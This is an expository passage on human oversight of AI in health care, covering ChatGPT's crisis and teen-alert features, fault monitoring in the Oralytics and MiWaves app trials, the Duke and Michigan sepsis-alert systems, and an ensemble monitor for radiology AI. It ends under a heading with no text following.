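A friend or parent can reach the person quickly and may care more than anyone else. But they must judge the danger without seeing what the person wrote, and usually without clinical training. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they shouldn't rely on it alone, since the contact may be unavailable.

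Trusted Contact also does nothing for people who haven't set it up. When an NPR producer opened a new ChatGPT account, the sign-up process did not mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that OpenAI described "good adoption" without giving numbers.

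Psychologists who spoke to NPR saw some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said people in her peer support groups wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, warned that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, since people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. The feature may therefore work best for people who already know how to ask for help.

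### Testing the alerts to parents

Outsiders have tested ChatGPT's parental alerts by staging crises, but this kind of evidence is missing for Grow Therapy's coach. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to apply these protections automatically to users who give an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, then had testers pose as teenagers.

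In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these conversations produced an alert, although some lasted up to an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Fowler, who works with the institute, reports four alerts across its broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute suspects that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, an alert would be least likely when a teenager mentions suicide for the first time.

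A dozen accounts is a small sample, and none of them produced an alert. If the accounts were independent, that result would be compatible with a system that alerts parents in up to about 22% of such cases, which would still be a poor record. But the accounts may all have failed for the same reason. OpenAI told the institute after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after those first several hours.

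OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The two alerts in that title and Fowler's four alerts probably come from different sets of tests. The institute receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial control over its results.

The alert system would not have covered some teenagers. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They gave clues that they were young, such as middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teenage version.

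It is also unclear which part of the alert system failed. The software may not have flagged the staged conversations, or human reviewers may have seen them and decided against an alert, perhaps because they suspected a test. The first problem would call for more sensitive software, and the second for different instructions to the reviewers. OpenAI could find out by checking whether its reviewers received those conversations.

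## Two trials whose algorithm kept learning, Oralytics and MiWaves

Testers of ChatGPT's parental alerts could not tell which part of the system had failed. The researchers behind two US trials of health apps have published much more about their own software, including what broke, how long repairs took and what participants received in the meantime.

The Oralytics app encouraged people at risk of dental disease to brush well. Its 79 participants, from dental clinics at UCLA, each used an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. MiWaves aimed to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, and each took part for 30 days in spring 2024. In both trials, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt, such as feedback on their brushing or a suggestion for managing their mood. No one approved the prompts before they were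 sent, so the oversight was human-on-the-loop.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how statisticians, engineers and clinical staff monitored these algorithms. "Just-in-time adaptive interventions" are treatments that adjust to a person's situation from moment to moment, and an "online" algorithm keeps learning while people use it.

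### How a fault spreads

Both algorithms used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, scores the results and shifts towards the actions that score best. Oralytics scored brushing, and lowered the score when too many prompts might make later ones less effective. MiWaves scored how much participants used the app. Each algorithm used what it had learned to set the probability of sending a prompt, always between 20% and 80%, and then chose at random with that probability whether to send one. Because of these limits, every participant sometimes got a prompt and sometimes didn't, so the researchers could compare what happened with and without one.

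Suppose a toothbrush fails to upload its data and the software records a week of prompts followed by no brushing. The algorithm would learn that prompts don't work and send fewer of them, which would leave it with less evidence to correct the mistake. In Oralytics, the mistake would also affect other people, because a single model learned from everyone's data and updated itself every Sunday. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that such failures can spread "rapidly and silently".

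The shared model may not have been worth the risk of exposing everyone to the same bad data. The team chose it because each participant supplied only 140 decisions to learn from. But when Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated the trial afterwards in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, the shared model produced an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, only slightly above the 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person.

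A fault can also spoil a trial's records. In HeartSteps, an earlier trial of an app that encouraged physical activity, the software estimated step counts that had not arrived in time and used the estimates to make decisions. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made those decisions.

### Fallbacks written in advance

Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's time in the trial. The algorithm chose the prompts for the first two weeks of the schedule, using estimates where it didn't yet have data, and an even coin toss decided the rest. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it followed the last one saved. If the software couldn't build a schedule at all, a coin toss decided every prompt. When a participant's data were missing or damaged, the software stored what it had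 but did not learn from it.

MiWaves did not store a schedule on the phone. If its algorithm failed to respond, the central software chose at random with equal odds, and if an update failed, the algorithm kept using its previous rules.

A coin toss is a sensible fallback here because neither sending a prompt nor withholding one is dangerous. It also preserves the comparison between prompts and no prompts, whereas an engineer improvising during a crash might send everyone the same thing and leave no record of why.

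### Red: harm to participants or to the data

A red issue compromises participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, and the team must fix it immediately. One example is an algorithm that sends far too many prompts or none. Oralytics staff checked a dashboard for this every day, while MiWaves had automatic checks that emailed the staff and engineers.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, gives the thresholds. Oralytics raised a red issue if a participant got a prompt at all 14 decision points in a week, or at none. MiWaves raised one if a participant got a prompt at more than 80% or less than 20% of them, meaning at least 12 of 14 or at most two. MiWaves also checked whether more than 80% of all active participants had received the same decision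 at one time. If the algorithm got stuck on "send", that check could catch it the same day, whereas the Oralytics rule would need a week.

The MiWaves weekly rule should have raised some false alarms. If a participant has a 50% chance of a prompt each time, the probability of getting at least 12 or at most two in a week is about 1.3%. Over four weeks, 122 participants would produce about six such results by chance. At the maximum probability of 80%, a participant would reach the upper threshold in 45% of weeks. Yet Trella and colleagues report no detections of an unreasonable number of prompts in either trial. Perhaps staff dismissed the alerts as chance, or the check worked differently from its published description.

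Nobody had listed the red issue that did occur. Twice during MiWaves, the cloud computer ran so short of memory that the central software malfunctioned and the algorithm and its database crashed. The algorithm and the central software shared one machine, so a problem with one could crash the other. The team added memory and set up an automatic email alert for when memory use passed a threshold. The alert later went off once, and the team added memory again.

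Oralytics also had a data loss that seems to meet the definition of red. An engineering fault caused the system to save the data of seven of the 79 participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude those participants from their analysis. Trella and colleagues don't report when anyone noticed the fault. A check that only confirmed that data had been saved might have missed it, because the software may have saved the wrong data.

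### Yellow: the algorithm cannot learn or choose properly

A yellow issue stops the algorithm from learning or choosing prompts normally, but a fallback protects the participant. It also triggers an immediate email, though the engineers have longer to respond. The Oralytics algorithm went down in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones followed the saved schedules until engineers restarted the system the next day. The incident log lists two affected days for each failure, so together the failures affected about 190 of the trial's 11,060 decisions, or 1.7%.

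Another fault appeared as more participants joined the trial. The algorithm requested data from the central software more often than the software allowed, and some requests came back empty. An automatic check caught the problem and emailed the engineers, who arranged a more efficient way of making requests. The log records one participant affected for six days in late November. The fallback kept the bad data out of the model during that time.

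The most worrying yellow issue came on the first day of MiWaves. Staff removed some participants who had enrolled fraudulently without updating the algorithm's list, so it gave some participants decisions meant for others. The engineers fixed this within a day. The yellow grade is hard to justify, since the team's definition of red includes failing to recognise that someone has left the trial. Sending a participant someone else's prompt is harmless, but the same mistake could be fatal if an algorithm were assigning medicines.

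### Green: a problem that someone must write down

A green issue needs a written record so that analysts can account for it later. Every red or yellow issue also stays open as a green issue until someone documents the time, the participants affected, the fallback used and the repair.

Early in Oralytics, clinical staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the central software had not waited long enough to receive all the schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. The responsible team fixed the fault the next business day, and the algorithm's engineers recorded who had been affected and when. Without that record, an analyst might have treated undelivered prompts as ineffective.

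This incident got a green grade, apparently because the fault lay outside the algorithm, even though some participants had missed their treatment. Grading by the source of the fault makes sense for dividing work between engineering teams, but a grade meant to protect patients should depend on what happened to them, whichever component failed.

A person found this fault too. The automatic checks focused on the algorithm, which had worked correctly, but the staff could see that the numbers on the dashboard looked wrong. The staff then contacted both engineering teams, as the teams had agreed beforehand (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*).

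### Who could suspend the algorithm

In both trials, an alert went to the engineers, who diagnosed, fixed and documented the fault. The escalation path, as described, doesn't include the ethics boards at UCLA and the University of Michigan, which had approved the protocols. An investigator would have had to decide whether a fault was serious enough to report to them. The official registry entry for MiWaves, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults* (2023), lists the sponsor and investigators as responsible for safety and Inbal Nahum-Shani as the responsible party. She and Vivek Shetty, who led Oralytics, co-authored the monitoring papers, so they presumably knew about the faults.

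Neither trial seems to have had an independent data and safety monitoring board. The 2022 Oralytics registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists "No" for such a board, and a copy of the MiWaves registration, trials.co's *Pilot Project 1. Feasibility Pilot of a JITAI to Reduce Cannabis Use* (2023), has no entry for one. Going without a board is reasonable when the treatment is a phone notification. In a riskier trial, the engineers' log would be very useful to a board, which could otherwise mistake a software fault for a treatment effect. Trella and colleagues present their system as an addition to such boards.

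They don't name anyone with the authority to suspend the algorithm while the trial continued. In practice, the engineers could do it, since they ran the software and the fallbacks would take over. The two Oralytics crashes tested this by accident, and participants kept receiving prompts. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* explains that researchers can't alter a preregistered trial's algorithm after launch without jeopardising the trial's validity. Suspending the algorithm this way would not have broken the protocol, however, because the fallbacks were part of the plan.

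But the right fallback depends on the reason for the suspension. If the Oralytics algorithm had learned something harmful, the saved schedules would have continued to apply it for up to two weeks, so the coin toss would have been safer. A protocol could set the fallback in advance with a stop criterion. For example, after any red issue caused by the algorithm, everyone could get the coin toss until a named investigator restores normal service.

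Repairing the algorithm requires more care than suspending it. The MiWaves team found a bug that gave the algorithm the wrong time of day for some decisions, and installed a corrected version mid-trial. The team gave the new version its own number so that analysts can tell which version made each decision. Ghosh and colleagues advise against manual changes during a trial but accept that bugs may require them.

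### When the software works and the lesson is wrong

The yellow grade covers technical failures such as damaged data. By design, it excludes errors of reasoning, such as a poor starting assumption or a change in the mix of participants. An algorithm can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from good data without triggering an alert.

This may have happened in Oralytics. The algorithm appeared to learn that morning prompts helped people who had been brushing badly, had received several prompts recently and had not opened the app the day before. To test this, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no benefit in that situation. The simulated algorithms often seemed to learn the same thing, so the original finding was probably due to chance. In some other situations, the evidence of learning held up. The researchers could do this analysis only after the trial, when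 the algorithm had already acted both on the lessons that held up and on those that were probably due to chance.

The MiWaves algorithm also aimed to increase app use, on the assumption that this would reduce cannabis use. If some prompts had kept people on the app but made them think about cannabis more, the algorithm would have sent more of those prompts, and every check would have passed. Somebody therefore needs to monitor the health outcome itself. Because prompts are chosen at random, an independent statistician could do this every few weeks during a trial by comparing cannabis use after prompts with cannabis use after no prompts.

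Neither trial had a control group, so they couldn't show whether people did better with the app than without it. UCLA has since registered a randomised trial of digital coaching for tooth brushing, listed in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*. This trial may be the second phase that the Oralytics team planned.

### From toothbrushing to insulin

If a similar algorithm adjusted insulin doses, its developers could still grade faults, write fallbacks in advance, number each version and log every decision. These practices take little effort and don't depend on the treatment.

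The fallbacks would have to change. Tossing a coin to decide whether someone gets insulin would be indefensible. Returning to the last dose a clinician approved would be better, but could still be dangerous if the patient had stopped eating. In these trials, a fallback downgraded a red issue to yellow. It could not do so for insulin, because a patient on the fallback dose would still need a clinician's attention within minutes or hours, and an email read the next business day would be far too slow.

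The algorithm would also need less freedom to experiment. Trella and colleagues note that when an action can have side effects, as with a drug, researchers should restrict the algorithm's options according to the patient's condition. For insulin, this could mean forbidding any increase when blood sugar is low, whatever the algorithm has learned. Even if nobody had time to approve every dose, a clinician could oversee the learning by checking which patients' doses would change most before approving each weekly update.

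Ghosh and colleagues extend the method with advice drawn from the faults in these trials. They recommend running each component separately so that one can't use up the memory another needs, and keeping the exact data behind each decision, including any estimates. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams also saved enough information to recalculate each update and confirm that it matched the log.

This is harder with a chatbot. Trella and colleagues expect language models to need extra safeguards, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Ghosh and colleagues add that suppliers of commercial devices and cloud services can change their software without notice. NEDA says this happened with Tessa, and such a change would not have appeared in a log of the charity's own decisions.

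## Sepsis alerts, the nurses who watch them and the power to switch them off

Oralytics staff found one fault because the numbers on a dashboard looked wrong. Some hospital nurses watch a similar screen day and night, mainly to find problems with patients rather than with the software. The screen lists people who may be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids is associated with fewer deaths, but sepsis can be hard to diagnose, so many hospitals use software to estimate each patient's risk from the medical record.

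As with crisis alerts for chatbots, a nurse who checks sepsis alerts will notice false alarms much more easily than patients the system missed. A false alarm can also lead staff to give antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them.

### From a score to an antibiotic at Duke

Duke University Hospital's earlier automatic warnings about deteriorating patients were so frequent that staff grew tired of them, and patients did no better. When the hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, it therefore sent the alerts to its rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe this arrangement in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

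Suppose a man arrives at the hospital at 2 p.m. with a cough and a fever. Every five minutes, Sepsis Watch collects new data from his record and checks whether he already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. Every hour, a deep learning model estimates his risk of meeting them within the next four hours. At 3 p.m. he appears on a red card, which means high risk. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital sees the card on a tablet, reads his chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for him.

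If the physician agrees that he probably has sepsis, the nurse moves him to a treatment list. The emergency staff then have three hours to take a blood culture, measure his lactate (a chemical that rises when organs are short of oxygen) and give antibiotics. The nurse follows their progress on the tablet. If a doctor has ordered an antibiotic but nobody has given it, the nurse phones the bedside nurse. The doctor who admits him can see from a note in the record what remains to be done.

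This arrangement has two humans in the loop, the nurse and the physician. Duke also matched the number of alerts to the staff available by choosing a threshold that would give one nurse no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and seven more were at high risk, so a nurse with other duties had to make a call roughly every 70 minutes.

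The system was available for 99.34% of its six-month pilot and down for about 29 hours. In one of the failures, the data stopped updating. That could be more dangerous than a blank screen, because a nurse might see an unchanged list and assume that no new patients needed attention. Duke had sensibly built a separate page to monitor the data feed.

### Delays between the alert and the doctor

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Nurses felt uncomfortable phoning about a high-risk patient whose chart contained very little, so they often waited for more results. If the physician was then busy resuscitating someone, the nurse might wait another hour or two. The model predicts only four hours ahead, so these delays could use up much of the warning time.

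Duke's governance committee, made up of nursing, medical and administrative leaders, received a weekly report on the system. The report included the median time patients stayed on the first list before a nurse moved them to another. The median is useful, but it wouldn't show whether an occasional patient waited two hours.

Some calls gave the physicians no new information. One physician said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, although the order showed that the doctor was already thinking about infection. The developers had included clinicians' actions, such as tests and antibiotics, in the model's inputs because this made its predictions more accurate. Another physician remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call.

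The physicians still preferred a nurse's call to an automatic pop-up, which they were more likely to ignore. One reported becoming more vigilant about sepsis from imagining the nurses "upstairs", looking down. If other physicians reacted the same way, Sepsis Watch may have helped patients it never flagged.

### The nurses' unofficial work

The tablet showed nurses whom to call, but they had to work out for themselves how to get a busy stranger to listen. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change, asked whether it was a good time, and mentioned something from the chart to show that they had read it. At first, they also had to deal with some physicians' worry that they could be sued for ignoring a warning.

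In *Repairing Innovation*, an ethnographic study of Sepsis Watch, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". A new system disrupts existing habits and relationships, and somebody has to repair them before it can function. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, including the emotional labour of telling doctors things they might not want to hear. Elish and Watkins argue that institutions often overlook and undervalue such work. A hospital that bought the software and assigned the calls to whoever was free would probably get worse results than Duke did.

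The nurses also had to defend scores they couldn't explain. Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse who helped introduce the system, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient.

The nurses could raise concerns and follow up on late antibiotics, but only the physician could decide that a patient needed treatment for sepsis. "I don't try to argue with them," one nurse told Sandhu and colleagues, adding that the physicians know the patient while the nurse is looking at a computer screen. Another thought that pressing a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well".

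That deference is often reasonable, since the physician can examine the patient and the model is sometimes wrong. But in the workflow that Sendak and colleagues describe, the escalation path ends with the attending physician. If a patient's risk kept rising after the physician had dismissed the alert, the nurse could only call the same physician again. Letting the nurse consult a second physician in such cases would add little work and would not require the nurse to overrule anyone.

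Because of the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis, which removed some of the most annoying interruptions. The evidence is limited because only 15 people took part, all volunteers, and four had helped design the system. Elish also co-authored the paper by Sendak and colleagues, so she was not a complete outsider.

The four main goals of Duke's governance committee were to promote use of the app, train staff, report on its performance and plan for its future after the pilot; they did not include deciding when to switch the app off.

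### The Michigan alerts that stopped in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital used a different product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic health records that Epic Systems sells. The model scored each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a score of six or more triggered an alert.

In spring 2020, the hospital began admitting patients with COVID-19, and its nurses reported that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that felt "untenable", Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's clinical AI committee, later told Piatek (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The committee switched off the alerts in April. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that this was three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, but not when the first nurse complained, so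 the committee's response time is unknown.

The published accounts mention only the nurses' reports as the evidence for the decision. Wong and colleagues, who included Singh, counted the alerts afterwards. Their figures combine 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and line them up by the week of the first COVID-19 case:

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
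|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed at 9% or 10%. A written stop criterion of, say, 12% in any week would have triggered a review at the end of the third week, on day 21. Michigan paused its alerts between day 21 and day 28. If its own figures resembled the average, the nurses acted at most a week later than an automatic weekly check would have. A daily check might have triggered a review sooner.

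### Whether the model had failed

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh also co-signed, attributes the surge to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the patients it now scores. Fever was a useful clue to bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, but became much less useful once many patients had a fever from COVID-19.

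The alert counts can't confirm this explanation, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. Three weeks before the first case, 10,159 patients generated 953 alerts a day. The number of patients later fell to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients had generated alerts, daily alerts would have risen only to 14% of the number of patients. They rose to 21%, so cancelled surgery explains only part of the increase. The 410 additional alerts a day could have been false alarms or correct warnings about severely ill patients.

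*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan paper, cites earlier research in which the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If that finding is right, the hospital could have raised its alert threshold from six instead of stopping the alerts. Epic recommended a threshold between five and eight.

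But even when alerts are accurate, there can be too many for the available staff to handle. Hospitals had also designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. The committee had good reason to act on the nurses' reports without waiting to find out exactly what had gone wrong.

Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues mention a replacement for the alerts. Doctors and nurses presumably relied on their own observation, as they had before the hospital installed the model. The model seems to have kept running in the background, since Kamran and colleagues had scores up to December 2020. The alerts seem to have returned too, because Singh told Piatek that the hospital "uses" a threshold of six, after the alert counts came out in November 2021. The letter's word "decommission" is probably too strong.

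### How well the Epic model predicted sepsis

When Michigan paused the alerts, nobody outside Epic had published a validation of the model. The first major one came from Michigan in June 2021 and covered nearly 30,000 patients. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who didn't. It identified 7% of the patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

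Kamran and colleagues then examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations to see whether the model warned doctors before they recognised sepsis themselves. They used a common measure, the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
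|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 4.9% of patients developed sepsis. Alerts that came before doctors had acted had a positive predictive value of 5%, so they were about as informative as picking patients at random. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability came from data that clinicians generated after they suspected sepsis. The Duke physician who got a call after every blood culture had noticed a similar problem.

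The last row is a hard test for any model because doctors sometimes order a lactate measurement or a blood culture when they are only mildly suspicious, and the record contains little early in a stay. A simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders scored only 0.51 at the same stage. When the researchers counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the Epic model reached 0.55, better but still poor.

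Other hospitals got different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and those hospitals arguably needed it most.

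### The second version

Epic has since replaced the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the new version uses the current international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The results varied a lot between institutions, positive predictive value was low, and staff still faced many alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

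These figures are much higher than 0.47, but a fair comparison would have to stop counting at the same point, before doctors begin to act. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the common practice of judging such a model only once per patient, for example by the highest score during the stay. A nurse doesn't know at 3 p.m. which score will be the highest. Hospitals need to know how often an alert is right when it arrives, and whether there is still time to act on it.

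Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, on 205,005 past visits to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. This suggests that the model can work beyond the hospital that built it, though a test on old records can't show whether nurses there would get through to the doctors.

### The risk of switching an alert off

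A model that predicts poorly can still help patients if its alerts prompt faster treatment. Before Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, 90% of emergency patients who developed sepsis had a blood culture within three hours, but only 62% received antibiotics in that time. This means at least 28% had a culture but no antibiotics within three hours. A phone call might have led to faster treatment for these patients, even if the doctor learned nothing new from it.

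Whether alerts achieve this in practice seems to depend on the hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the Epic model did not speed up antibiotics. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's nursing director describes a trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio, that ended early because the alerts and the team's response to them worked so well. The hospital then turned the alerts on for all its emergency patients. Epic has an interest in reporting good results, and trials that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the benefit, but the trial is a reason not to assume that the model was useless everywhere.

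The strongest figure comes from a different model, which predicts general deterioration. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that patients whose alerts could bring a rapid response team had a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days than similar patients whose alerts could not, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the difference in deaths.

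Suppose that the effect is real and that a hospital pauses such a system for a period in which 1,000 patients would have triggered an alert. If 100 of them would die without a response, 84 would die with one. The pause would lead to about 16 extra deaths, but nobody could identify them because each would look like an ordinary death from a serious illness. False alarms, however, interrupt nurses, who can complain about them. A committee that hears only about the false alarms will therefore tend to switch systems off too often.

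A hospital can guard against this by measuring the benefit before a crisis. Duke planned to compare treatment times, deaths and intensive care admissions before and after the launch, and to check whether doctors were overtreating patients. A before-and-after comparison would have been little use at Michigan because the pandemic changed almost everything else at the same time. If there is time, a committee could first pause the alerts on randomly chosen wards and compare how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics there and on the other wards. It should also keep the model running silently, as Michigan seems to have done, so that staff can check later which patients it would have flagged.

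### Who monitors hospital models, and what it costs

Michigan's nurses noticed a surge in alerts because it interrupted their work, which doesn't happen when a model raises too few. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm reminded cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who were likely to die. During the pandemic, it became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths and failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A routine technical check revealed the problem, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, said that many institutions do not routinely check how their algorithms perform.

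The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion after bringing together leaders from several health organisations. *AI Monitoring*, the institute's report, says that most health systems lack the staff or money to monitor their AI comprehensively, and that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. This is informed opinion, not a survey, so it doesn't give the share of hospitals that monitor their models. Robert Califf went further when he led the FDA, saying he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in use. Michigan's published evaluations suggest that this was too pessimistic, but Michigan has a large research university to draw on.

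Stanford needed 115 hours of work to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, auditing 20 models once a year would take 1,150 hours, a little over half of one full-time job. The delay is a bigger problem than the workload. The Stanford audit took eight to ten months to complete, while the pandemic transformed Michigan's alerts in three weeks, so an annual audit can't replace the people who see the alerts every day.

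Building and introducing a system takes far more work. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work, excluding work by students and trainees. Later hospitals can reuse some of that work, but *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites interviews with 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres who also found sepsis alerts complex and demanding to introduce. Winning over clinicians was particularly difficult.

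Some of the organisations that IHI consulted make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. This is a good division of labour because a nurse can recognise useless alerts without knowing that a laboratory has changed the format of its results. IHI recommends that every hospital set a schedule for checks and a threshold that triggers a formal decision about whether to keep the tool.

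Somebody must then be available to make that decision. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* describes the current form of the committee that Singh once led. It meets monthly and can call extra meetings. New models normally run in the background for six months before the committee considers them for use with patients. Endorsement requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of nine departments represented. The charter sets out no procedure for suspending a model already in use, and if a surge began the day after a meeting, the next regular meeting would be about a month away. A hospital could instead authorise a senior clinician on each shift to pause an alert or raise its threshold, and have the committee review the decision within a few days.

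## Software that warns radiologists when to doubt the AI

Michigan's decision to pause its sepsis alerts affected every patient in the hospital, but a radiologist usually needs to know whether to believe the AI's result on a particular scan. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Most of these radiology tools give the radiologist no dependable sign of when they are likely to be wrong.

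A hospital can't easily add warning software to a commercial AI product, because most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty need its training data or internal workings, which the vendor keeps private. To estimate uncertainty without them, the Stanford group has other models read the same scan.

### Five more models read the scan

The group's ensemble monitoring model (EMM) monitors AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained its five neural networks, each of a different design, on 18,370 scans from a public dataset (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*). Each network gives its own yes or no, and the monitor counts how many agree with the AI.

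Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after a fall, and the AI reports a bleed on her scan. Two of the five models also report one, so agreement is 40%. The radiologist sees a "decreased confidence" warning, which means setting the AI's result aside and reading the scan as usual, perhaps with a second opinion. The bright spot that the AI reported as a bleed might be a calcium deposit, which can look like fresh blood on CT.

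The researchers set the thresholds using radiologists' advice and the AI's accuracy at each level of agreement:

| Models that agree with the AI | AI reports a bleed | AI reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| None | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

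The right-hand column is surprisingly lenient. If the AI had found no bleed on the woman's scan but four of the five models had, the radiologist would have received no warning. This reduces false alarms, because most "no bleed" results are correct, but a missed bleed is usually the more dangerous mistake.

### What the monitor caught and missed

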